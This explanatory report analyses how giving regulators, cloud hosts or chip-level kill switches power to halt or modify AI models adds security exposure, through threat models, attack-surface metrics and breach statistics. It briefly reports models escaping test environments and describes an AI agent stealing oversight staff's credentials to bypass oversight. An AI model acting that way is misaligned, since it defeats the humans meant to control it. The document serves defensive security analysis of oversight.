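# How Adding Parties That Can Halt or Modify an AI Model Enlarges Its Attack Surface

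## Who can halt or change an AI model, and why their number matters for security

A commercial AI model runs on computers in data centres, and somebody can always stop or change it. At first this was mainly the developer, the company that trained the model. In 2026 governments began to ask for some of that power. California's governor, arguing for emergency shutdowns in November, cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Supporters of such measures want another party to be able to stop a model in case the developer cannot or will not. But each added organisation has staff, passwords and email accounts that an attacker can target. How much easier does it become for an attacker to stop or change a model when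 one more organisation has the power to do so?

### The basic terms

To *halt* a model is to stop, suspend, slow or withdraw it without changing how it behaves when it runs. To *modify* a model is to change its behaviour by changing its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers), its standing instructions or its safeguards. If an attacker forces a halt, users lose the service and notice at once. A modified model can keep running with its refusals removed or a hidden instruction added, and it may be a while before anyone notices.

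An *overseer* is any organisation, inside or outside the developer, that can cause a model to halt or change. Its *override right* is the power to do this against the wishes of whoever is running the model. A regulator or the company that owns the data centre can hold such a right.

The remaining terms come from computer security. A system's *attack surface* is every point where an attacker could try to enter or influence it. A *credential* is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, a token or a cryptographic key. *Privileged access* lets someone make changes that ordinary users cannot, and an *endpoint* is a device or network address from which someone can reach the system. An engineer who can replace a model's weights has privileged access, the key that lets her in is a credential, and her laptop is an endpoint. All three are part of the developer's attack surface,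 and so is the engineer, since an attacker can lie to her or bribe her. Here, a *compromise* occurs when an attacker gains the use of an overseer's override right, whether by theft, deception, bribery or forgery.

### The security argument for leaving the power with the developer

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, describes a design principle for this kind of problem. Under *least privilege*, each program and user should have only the rights their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to guard against accidents as much as attacks. A program with few rights can do little damage when it goes wrong, and if somebody misuses a right, investigators have fewer holders of it to check.

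Applied to AI models, the principle supports a serious argument against outside overseers. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. An attacker who wants to halt or modify a model needs the use of one override right. It does not matter whose.
2. Every overseer needs people, credentials, endpoints or message channels in order to use its right, and no organisation secures all of these perfectly.
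3. The developer must hold the power in any case, because it trains, updates and repairs the model. An additional overseer therefore opens new ways in and closes none of the old ones.
4. An outsider's task is to judge whether a model is dangerous. It can do that, and warn the developer, without any power to stop the model itself.
5. Under least privilege, nobody should hold a right that their task does not require.

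Conclusion: the developer alone should hold the override right.

Some people who design shutdown mechanisms acknowledge the danger. A 2024 proposal for computer chips that a regulator could disable remotely included a warning about the risks. Slashdot noted the warning in its summary and inferred that a badly implemented switch could become a target for cybercriminals.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a warning is enough, which is also the easiest claim to dispute. It holds only while the developer listens and is able to act. Officials who want a shutdown power mostly want it for cases where the developer does neither. If they must stop a model whose developer refuses, they need some power of compulsion, and least privilege permits it, provided that they get the narrowest power that works. A willing developer may also find that its own shutdown controls don't reach far enough.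 *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that stopping an AI agent that has escaped its container without the operator's knowledge may require several broad interventions at once, with more coordination among those who control them.

The premises also fall short of the conclusion because they show that an additional overseer makes an attacker's work easier, or at any rate no harder, but not by how much. An agency with a poorly guarded login to the developer's servers and an agency that is allowed to write the developer a letter each add one overseer, though nobody defending a network would treat them as equal risks.

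### Orders, accounts and built-in controls

The added exposure depends first on what kind of control the overseer has. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish the official who orders a shutdown from the "intervention owner", their term for whoever has technical control of the switch and can carry out the order. The two may be separate organisations, and the intervention owner need not be the developer. Based on this distinction, an override right can take three forms.

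**An order that the developer must carry out.** The overseer tells the developer to act, and the developer's own engineers do all the work, under threat of a fine or a lawsuit if they refuse. This mainly adds an *order channel* to the attack surface, the route by which an outside authority tells the developer to act, such as a letter, email, portal or telephone call. An attacker must either forge an order or trick or bribe a real official into issuing one, and the developer's staff must then believe it. Feldgoise and colleagues note that anyone issuing such an order may have to answer, among other questions, who owns the mechanism and how to contact them, and an attacker would start by asking the same things.

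An overseer with an account on the systems that run the model can log in and halt or change the model by itself. A thief who steals the credential can do the same at any hour, without the agreement of anyone at the developer. The harm depends on how much the account controls. Feldgoise and colleagues describe hardware interventions that range from disconnecting a single chip to disconnecting an entire data centre. A cloud host, the company whose machines a developer rents, can also act directly. It may have no login to the developer's own software, but it administers the computers that software runs on and can stop the model by shutting them down.

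**Some controls are built into software or chips** and stop the model when a signal arrives or a permission runs out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, a software firm that Salesforce owns. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account, and the software then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working. MuleSoft claims that the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed a more drastic control, a chip that runs only with a valid "operating license". According to Slashdot's summary, a regulator would periodically renew the licence, the chip's producer could administer it, and a chip with an expired licence would slow down or stop.

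A built-in control concentrates risk because someone has to hold the key that signs the licences, and a thief who took that key could reach every chip that accepts it. If licences expire, an attacker could also cause a halt without stealing anything, by blocking the renewal. Engineers could reduce this weakness with long grace periods, but deliberate halts would then take longer too.

The three forms mix in practice. The operator of MuleSoft's switch, for example, presumably needs an account to reach it. The safeguards of one form may then not carry over to another. If a government sent its order to the cloud host instead of the developer, the developer's engineers would not have the chance to ask whether the order is genuine.

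### Who holds the power in December 2026

Frazier (2026), writing with Lisa Klaassen in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, said in October that it remained "dangerously unclear" who triggers an AI kill switch and what it shuts off. That is a fair comment on the debate, but the laws and proposals are clearer about what form each power takes.

*Article 93* of the AI Act already allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model halt it by restricting its availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it. The Commission may also request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. Mitigation can mean new safeguards or retraining, so the article covers modification as well. Before any request, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for such models, may open a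 structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101* in the European Commission's text. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Commission therefore has an override right in the form of an order, but the process is rather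 slow. This is a drawback in an emergency, though it also gives a developer plenty of time to check whether a request is real.

California's proposal would work much faster. A state report of 16 November 2026, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends letting officials order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Under the terms reported in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would bind at once, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed. The state's emergency services office would investigate afterwards.

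The developer would still have the first responsibility to act. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that companies and their cloud providers would prepare containment plans covering how to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. According to the same article, the state report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. The recommendations need legislation to take effect, and lawmakers could introduce new bills only from 7 December.

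On 12 June 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department used export-control law to make the developer Anthropic cut off foreign users from two models (Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut systems down. The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

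| Holder | Form of the override right | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Account on its own systems, plus any controls it builds in | Yes |
| Cloud host | Account on the machines beneath the model | Yes, as a technical ability, wherever a developer rents its machines |
| European Commission | Order: a request under Article 93, with fines behind it | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
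| US Commerce Department | Order: a directive under export-control law | Yes, existing law; used in June 2026 |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Order to the developer | No, a bill |
| State of California | Order to the developer | No, a proposal of November 2026 |

Outside evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, are missing from the table because they usually have access to a model without an override right. For example, the California governor's executive order of September 2026, summarised in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026), asked experts to consider placing an independent verification organisation inside each frontier laboratory. The organisation would audit the company on site and continually check that the kill switch works, but none of its listed duties lets it use the switch. Under the November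 recommendations, such organisations would pass unredacted findings to the state, and state officials would issue any order to halt. An attacker could still gain valuable information by stealing an evaluator's login, but the login would carry an override right only if somebody gave the account more rights than testing requires, which least privilege is meant to prevent.

### Why a simple count misleads

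All four government entries in the table are orders, and none gives an official a login to a developer's servers. If Congress and California both enact their plans, the number of organisations in the table whose stolen credentials would let a thief stop a model directly stays at two, the developer and its cloud host. Both had that ability before any legislature took up the issue. The number of overseers would rise from four to six, but that doesn't necessarily mean the danger would grow by half.

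Some kill-switch measures add no overseer, because they leave the switch with the company that already has it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The governor vetoed the bill.

An attacker can still forge an order, and the forgery is harder to detect when the developer must comply quickly. A forged request in the Commission's name would have to go undetected through weeks or months of correspondence with officials whom the developer knows. If a California law required instant obedience, the developer might have time for only one telephone call to check a forged order.

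A count of overseers can also understate the attack surface. "State of California" is one row in the table, but the number of officials who could send a convincing order might be two or fifty, depending on how the legislature drafts the law. The containment plans that California wants developers to prepare with their cloud providers could have a larger effect. If those plans give a provider's staff a rehearsed procedure for cutting off a named model on request, an attacker could deceive more people into doing so, even though the number of overseers hasn't changed.

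## What one additional overseer adds to defend

An attacker who wants an overseer's power goes after specific targets, such as a duty officer's password or the telephone line the overseer uses to give orders. Security engineers list such targets in a *threat model*, a structured description of a system as an attacker would see it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar et al., 2025) presents a threat model for the people who supervise AI systems. The team, most of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that human oversight, usually discussed as a safeguard, is also a new attack surface. Their analysis is conceptual and contains no measurements, leaving practitioners to work out how easy each attack would be and how much damage it could do.

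### The parts of an overseer

The model starts from a data-flow diagram. The oversight personnel, who watch an AI system and can intervene in it, are at its centre. The AI system sends them operating data, and they send back interventions, such as a shutdown command or a correction to the AI model's parameters. Their own software helps them interpret the data and decide what to do. Users of the AI system report problems to them. Their superiors, such as the organisation's management, send them instructions and receive reports, and an external advisory board sends them guidelines.

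Ditz and colleagues then mark five *privilege boundaries*, lines at which one party has more rights than the other, including the right to intervene. These separate:

- users from the AI system
- users from the oversight personnel
- the AI system from the oversight personnel
- the oversight personnel from their superiors
- the oversight personnel from the advisory board

They also list three entry points: the users' login, the oversight personnel's login, and whatever access superiors have to the oversight system. The advisory board has no entry point because it has no privileges in the system.

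A regulator that can only send orders doesn't fit this scheme very well. Like the board, it has no login, but it expects to be obeyed as a superior would. Someone who checked only the three entry points could overlook a forged letter from the regulator, so the list should include the order channel as a fourth entry point. Ditz and colleagues expect additions of this kind and call their list of risks a starting point.

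The diagram also describes a single oversight team. An outside overseer would bring its own personnel, software and superiors, so the defenders would have to protect a second set of most of what the diagram shows.

What would an attacker want from all this? The personnel's credentials are the obvious prize, since they open the oversight system with high privileges. The system may also hold sensitive data about users. Beyond these and the usual concerns of computer security (keeping information secret, correct and available), Ditz and colleagues want to protect four conditions that earlier research identified as necessary for effective oversight:

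- **Epistemic access:** the personnel understand the AI system well enough to judge it.
- **Causal power:** they can intervene in what it does.
- **Self-control:** they make their own decisions, free of malicious influence.
- **Fitting intentions:** their goals match the purpose of the oversight.

An attacker can destroy some of these without touching a computer. Threatening an official's family would take away her self-control, and bribing her would replace her intentions with the briber's.

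### Six classes of attack

Ditz and colleagues identify the threats using STRIDE, a standard scheme from 1999 whose name is an acronym for six classes of attack. The table gives examples of each class as it applies to an overseer.

| Class | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity, often with stolen credentials | An email that imitates the IT helpdesk tricks an official into giving up her password |
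| Tampering | Alters data, software or messages in transit | An intruder edits the operating data so that a dangerous model looks safe |
| Repudiation | Does something forbidden where nobody can trace it | A bribed official halts a model and deletes the log entry |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | A spy learns what would lead the overseer to intervene |
| Denial of service | Keeps legitimate users out | A flood of traffic cuts the overseer off from the model |
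| Elevation of privilege | Gains more rights than he started with | An evaluator's read-only login becomes one that can halt the model |

The attacker may also be the AI itself. Ditz and colleagues describe an agent that uses poorly secured tools to obtain personnel's credentials and then acts in their name, which bypasses oversight completely. Each additional overseer with an account gives a model inclined to do this another set of credentials to try to steal.

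Unlike the other classes of attack, denial of service usually leaves the model roughly where it would have been if the regulator had never had an override right. Attackers who knock the regulator offline don't gain the use of that right. This is a reason to doubt the regulator's value in a crisis, but it is hardly a drawback of having added it. The exceptions are when the developer has relaxed its own monitoring because it relied on the regulator, and when the model runs on chips whose licences the regulator has to keep renewing.

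### Weighing entry points instead of counting them

A defender cannot tell from a list of threats how much an additional overseer adds to the attack surface. Software researchers had the same problem when they tried to compare programs. Howard, Pincus and Wing (2003), in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, counted a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its known bugs. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, rejected plain counting as misleading because it assumes that every opportunity matters equally.

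They sort what an attacker can use into three groups: *methods*, the pieces of code that take in or send out data; *channels*, the connections through which an attacker reaches the program; and *data*, the stored items, such as files, that the program shares with the outside world. Each item then gets a weight:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do by using the item, and effort is the work of obtaining the access rights it requires. For instance, code that runs with an administrator's powers has high damage potential, and code that anyone can call without logging in takes little effort to use. The attack surface consists of three totals, one each for methods, channels and data. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is a later journal article on the approach.

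The weights change the comparison between two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. ProFTPD used 42 files that an attacker might exploit and Wu-FTPD used 44, so Wu-FTPD looks slightly worse on a plain count. Manadhata and colleagues gave every file a damage potential of 1 and set the effort at 1 for a file open to anyone, 3 for one that needs an ordinary login, 4 for one that needs ProFTPD's special account and 5 for one that needs the administrator's.

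- ProFTPD: 12/1 + 18/4 + 12/5 = 18.9
- Wu-FTPD: 9/1 + 12/3 + 23/5 = 17.6

Wu-FTPD has more files and the smaller surface, because more than half of its files require the administrator's account.

The effort an attacker needs matters in practice as well as in the calculation. Manadhata and colleagues describe how the Sasser worm spread through a flaw in a Windows interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, and the worm did not affect that version.

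The weights are a matter of judgement, though. The two programs had almost the same number of methods (107 and 109), and when Manadhata and colleagues compared those methods, which program scored higher depended on how far apart they set successive levels of privilege or access. In a survey of twenty system administrators, 70% agreed that the ratio of damage to effort indicates how likely attackers are to use an item. The team had not yet checked any program's score against real attacks.

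The metric also leaves out people, who are a large part of an overseer. It can't be expected to give a regulator a trustworthy number, but its two questions are still useful at every entry point: what could a thief do here, and what would he have to obtain first?

### A hypothetical regulator in three versions

Suppose a developer rents machines for its model, and a new law gives a regulator the power to halt the model. The regulator assigns six duty officers and a director to the job. This example is invented.

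In the first version, the regulator can only send orders. In a later version, the developer also gives the six duty officers accounts. To save work, it puts them on the control console its own engineers use, which can modify the model as well as halt it. In the last version, the regulator instead holds a cryptographic key, and chips that run models from twenty developers stop when they receive a signal signed with it. The table lists what each version adds.

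| | Sends orders | Also has accounts | Holds a built-in key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Passwords for the officials' email and the order portal | Six console logins and their recovery codes | The key, its backup copy and the codes that unlock both |
| Staff | Seven officials; the developer's employees who receive orders | The regulator's helpdesk, which can reset passwords; the developer's account administrators | The few people who guard the key; the engineers who write the code that obeys it |
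| Devices | Officials' laptops and telephones | Any device that can reach the console | The device that stores the key; every chip that accepts it |
| Channels | Email, portal, telephone | A remote connection into the developer's network | The path for halt signals; the route for replacing a stolen key |
| Suppliers | Email provider, telephone company, portal contractor | Makers of the login and remote-connection software | The chip maker; the maker of the storage device |
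| What a thief could do | Send a convincing order, which the developer may or may not obey | Halt or modify the model immediately | Halt the models of all twenty developers |

Some of these additions are on the developer's side: the employees who receive orders, the administrators who create accounts, and the code in the chips. Even a regulator with excellent security therefore creates new security work for the developer. The accounts also add to the order channel rather than replace it, since officials will still want to telephone the developer before they stop a model that many people use.

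The thief gains more than the length of the lists suggests. With an official's email account, he might be able to read the developer's confidential reports as well as forge an order. With a console login, he doesn't have to convince the developer's staff, and on this console he can also remove the model's safeguards. He can remove them only because of the developer's shortcut, since the law in this example required only a way to halt the model.

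The key cannot modify anything if the chips accept only a stop command. But a thief can copy a key without removing the original, so the regulator may learn of the theft only when the chips stop. He might not need the key if he finds a flaw in the code that checks it. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will end an incident, but the defender has to plan for the widest halt the key allows, because a thief would look for the most disruptive mechanism.

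Made-up weights can illustrate how the metric would rank the three versions. Suppose halting one developer's model does 2 units of damage and using a console login does 5. Suppose also that forging an order takes 4 units of effort, stealing a login takes 2, and stealing the key takes 8.

- Orders in the names of seven officials: 7 × 2/4 = 3.5
- Six console logins: 6 × 5/2 = 15
- One key that halts the models of twenty developers: (20 × 2)/8 = 5

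On these numbers, the logins are by far the worst addition, and it would take several more regulators with order powers to add as much attack surface. The key scores very low by comparison, yet its theft would do eight times the damage of a stolen login. Because the metric divides damage by effort, a rare disaster can score like a modest everyday risk. Anyone who applies it to built-in controls should therefore also look at the damage separately. The best-known opponent of such controls is worried about that damage.

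### Nvidia's case against kill switches in chips

Nvidia designs the graphics processors (GPUs) that do much of the world's AI computing. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's position in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nvidia's chips do far more than run chatbots. Hospitals use them in MRI machines, and they also run in air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.
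2. A remote switch in the chips would be a single point of failure, because whoever got hold of it could disable all of these at once.
3. Good security relies on several layers of safeguards, so that no single weakness can shut a system down.
4. A switch in hardware would be a permanent flaw that the chip's owner could not control.

Governments should therefore not require such switches, which Reber called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

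He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in means for the government to read what it encrypted. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the possibility of government access undermined users' trust. He does not object to software such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the owner chooses and controls it.

The single-point-of-failure argument is strong and applies directly to the key in the hypothetical. The claim of permanence is weaker because designers can provide a way to replace a stolen key, although that gives attackers another route to try. The appeal to the owner's consent does not cover the case that interests regulators most, in which the owner of the chips refuses to stop a dangerous model and a switch the owner controls is therefore useless.

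Reber also treats secret and public controls as much the same thing. BusinessWorld defines a backdoor as a hidden method of bypassing normal security controls. A kill switch that the law requires and the manufacturer documents is not hidden, so it isn't a backdoor in this sense, but its key would be just as valuable to a thief.

Nvidia had commercial reasons to say all this. China's regulator had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese at the same time, according to Kaohoon International's *Nvidia Urges US Lawmakers to Drop Absurd Chip-Tracking Mandates amid Chinese Scrutiny*. Chinese customers would presumably hesitate to buy chips that Washington could switch off. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less advanced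 chips to the region in the three months to October 2026, even while it was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Eastland also reports that Nvidia led the lobbying against an earlier bill that would have given American firms priority in buying AI chips. These interests don't make the single-point argument wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely on Nvidia's account of how large the danger is.

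### The reply from supporters of chip security

Reber's post came while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a bill to combat the smuggling of AI chips to China. Manufacturers would have to track where their advanced chips are and notify the government if they suspect prohibited users have them (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund supports the bill and answered Nvidia point by point in *The Chip Security Act*.

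The group's main reply is that the bill requires no kill switch. It quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The location check the group favours locates a chip to within about 50 miles by measuring how long a signal takes to travel. Engineers could add the check through a software update, the owner would control that software, and the chip would keep working anywhere. On the Clipper Chip, the group answers that a location check cannot read anybody's data, needs no new hardware and stays under companies' control. It also points out that chip companies profit from every sale, including those of chips that smugglers later divert.

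Others read the bill differently. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried a report that the bill, introduced in May 2025, "leaves the door open" to remote kill switches. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) said the bill would require an assessment of mechanisms to stop unauthorised use. Both accounts can be right, because a bill can require a study of shutdown mechanisms without requiring anyone to install one.

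The two sides hardly disagree about remote shutdown. CAIS Action Fund calls kill switches vulnerabilities and praises the bill for excluding them. Its reply therefore doesn't answer Reber's argument against designs that do stop chips, such as the expiring licences that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024. A defender of those designs could fairly say that the danger isn't new for a manufacturer that signs software updates for its chips, because it already guards a key that would be disastrous to lose. That defence doesn't help much if a regulator is to hold a second key.

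By late 2026 the debate over tracking had largely shifted in Congress's favour. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. In early December the bill received the final approval it needed to be included in the annual defence package, Eastland reports, though Congress had yet to pass the package.

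On 30 November Nvidia made its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a read-only program on each server that sends operating data to a cloud service Nvidia runs. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

Reber's post defended optional tools under the user's control. These customers can no longer decline the software, so Nvidia has dropped part of that standard, but it has not created a kill switch. A thief who broke into the service might learn where many valuable chips are. To stop the chips, he would need another capability, such as tampering with the program's updates so that the program could do more than read data.

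## Stolen credentials, devices and outside suppliers

The hypothetical regulator's six duty officers had logins to the developer's control console. An attacker who wanted access to that console would probably start with whichever employee, machine or supplier was easiest to compromise, rather than with one of the officers, and work towards the console from there. Security engineers call the first stage *initial access*, and the move from ordinary rights to an administrator's rights *privilege escalation*.

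### How an attacker climbs from a first foothold

Suppose the attacker targets a press officer at the regulator, who has no power to halt anything.

1. He gets her password. He may find it in a list that criminals compiled from breaches elsewhere, since people reuse passwords. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company, found that in the median organisation under 1% of accounts broke the rules on password complexity, but 4% used a password that had already leaked.
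2. He logs in as her. If the regulator also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone (*multi-factor authentication*), he has to get hold of that too.
3. He looks for the credentials of someone with more rights. A Windows computer holds login secrets in its memory, and an attacker with administrator's rights on that one machine can copy them. If someone from the IT department has recently logged in to repair the press officer's laptop, that person's credentials may be there.
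4. He uses those credentials to open other computers and repeats the search until he controls an account that manages the whole network.
5. He resets a duty officer's password, or waits on her laptop until she opens the console.

The third step is common. Verizon found that attackers copied credentials in this way in 20% of a set of incidents with unusually detailed records. Some organisations also have short routes from an ordinary user's account to an administrator's, which analysts can trace by mapping which accounts have rights over which others. In 16% of the organisations mapped this way, an attacker with a low-level account had at least about an 80% chance of taking over a key administrative account or system.

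Most attackers at this stage gain higher rights without exploiting a software flaw. Verizon gives inconsistent figures for the share of incidents that involved one (9% in one sentence, 17% by implication in the next), but both are well below half. Verizon also reviewed a standard catalogue of techniques for stealing credentials and gaining rights. Restricting permissions would help against about 65% of them, and installing security updates against only about 10%. These percentages don't reflect how often each technique is used, which varies widely, but they suggest that an overseer that updates its software promptly can remain exposed if too many of its staff have administrator's rights.

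Flaws matter much more for getting in. An attacker who finds one in a device that faces the internet, such as a firewall, may be able to run his own code on it without a password, and then continue from the third step. Defenders are usually slow to fix these flaws. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws present on their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Even the quickest organisations left 60% to 70% of cases unfixed after a week. The median number of catalogued flaws per organisation also rose from 11 to 16.

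The attacker may also get in through a supplier. Many suppliers have a standing connection to their customers' systems, often with high privileges because they install software or repair machines. An attacker who breaks into the supplier gets those privileges and can skip most of the steps otherwise needed to gain them.

### A stolen key at the US Treasury

In 2024 an attacker got into the Treasury through a supplier, BeyondTrust, which sells products for managing privileged access (TechTarget, 2024). The Treasury's head offices used BeyondTrust's cloud service for remote technical support, which let a technician work on an employee's computer from elsewhere. On 8 December BeyondTrust told the Treasury that someone had obtained a key that secured the service.

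The US Treasury (2024) told two senators that the intruder could use this key to override the service's security, reach certain employees' workstations and open unclassified documents on them. The department attributed the intrusion to a hacking group backed by the Chinese state. According to TechNadu's *US Treasury Breached via BeyondTrust’s Remote Support by Chinese State-Sponsored Actors*, the attackers used the key to reset local account passwords and raise their privileges, and investigators later found two previously unknown flaws in BeyondTrust's product.

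The damage the Treasury reported was modest. It took the service offline and found no evidence that the intruder still had access. But the intruder's route in is a concern for anyone planning to give a government agency an override right. The Treasury's account does not mention any employee giving away a password, and the first warning came from the supplier. If a regulator's duty officers had the same kind of support software on the laptops they used to reach a developer's console, a thief with the supplier's key might be able to act as any of them, even if their passwords were strong.

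A supplier can also lose the credentials that programs use to act for people. In 2025 attackers obtained such credentials, called *OAuth tokens*, from Salesloft Drift, an add-on to the Salesforce customer database. They then used the tokens to copy customers' data out of Salesforce, according to Verizon. In November the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into another supplier, Gainsight, and reached the Salesforce systems of 285 more customers.

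The attackers in these cases took information, and the accounts do not mention anyone shutting down a customer's systems. Whether they could have depends on what each key or token allowed its holder to do. A read-only token, for example, would let an attacker copy records but not halt a system.

### What Verizon counted

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The Verizon report is the best-known attempt to measure how common different methods are. The 2026 edition covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025 and draws on almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon analysed 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625 were confirmed breaches, with victims in 145 countries.

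Attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, which was the first known step in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. Phishing, the sending of deceptive messages, was the first known step in 16%. These figures exclude breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their own rights.

Summaries of the report cite two Verizon figures for credentials that measure different things. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* gives 13%, and SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* gives 39%.

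| Share of breaches | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 13% | Abuse of credentials as the first known step |
| 16% | The same, using the previous year's method |
| 39% | Abuse of credentials at any stage |
| 36% | Use of stolen credentials at any stage, in a separate tally of attack methods |

The gap between the last two figures probably comes from slightly different definitions and samples. On a like-for-like basis, credentials' share of first entry fell from 22% to 16% in a year. The published share fell further, to 13%, because Verizon had begun to count *pretexting*, in which an attacker invents a story to win a victim's help, as a separate way in. Some of those cases would previously have been counted under credentials.

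The 39% figure is more useful to an overseer, because someone who enters through an unpatched firewall still has to log in as a duty officer, or as someone with power over a duty officer's account, before he can halt a model through the console. A regulator that read only the 13% figure might spend its money on patching and neglect to protect the logins that an intruder would need.

### What "third-party involvement" means

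The most striking figure in the report is that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches, up from 30% the year before. The previous edition had already reported a doubling from 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). It would be easy to conclude that attackers now reach half of their victims through a supplier's network, but Verizon counts three kinds of case:

- **A flaw or hidden entrance in a supplier's software.** The victim runs the software on its own systems. Most of the exploited flaws in the report belong here.
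- **Data on a supplier's systems.** The attacker breaks into the supplier, or steals the customer's account there.
- **A supplier with a connection to the victim.** The attacker breaks into the supplier first and uses its network link or credentials to get inside the customer.

Failing to update a commercial firewall therefore counts as third-party involvement, even if the manufacturer did nothing after selling it. The 48% must overlap heavily with the 31% for software flaws, and some of its growth probably reflects the growth in exploited flaws. It doesn't measure how often attackers come in through a supplier's connection.

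The distinction matters because an overseer with an account on a developer's systems would be an outsider of the third kind. To the developer, a regulator's console logins would look much like a maintenance firm's. The regulator also has its own suppliers, as the Treasury did, and the developer may never have heard of them.

Suppliers are often slow to fix basic weaknesses in their cloud accounts. Verizon examined data from inside suppliers' systems and found that only 23% of the suppliers had fully fixed missing or faulty multi-factor authentication. They took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. In a separate set of data, 37% of organisations had at least one administrator account without multi-factor authentication on their rented computing infrastructure. The figure was 14% for Snowflake, a data-storage company whose customers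 had suffered a wave of thefts through stolen logins. Verizon's analysts take this to mean that most Snowflake customers learned from the thefts.

### Why these are not chances of a breach

These percentages describe organisations that had already suffered a breach, so a regulator cannot use them to estimate how likely it is to suffer one. In an appendix to the report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against using the data this way. An attack entered the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, and the record reached a contributor and met Verizon's standards. The data therefore leave out failed attacks and organisations that had no breach that year.

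If ten out of 1,000 regulators suffer a breach in a given year, and third parties play a part in 48% of the breaches, then about five regulators have a breach involving a third party. That is a chance of about 0.5% for any one regulator. If 200 regulators suffered a breach, the same 48% would imply a chance of almost 10%. Verizon's data cannot show which case is closer to reality.

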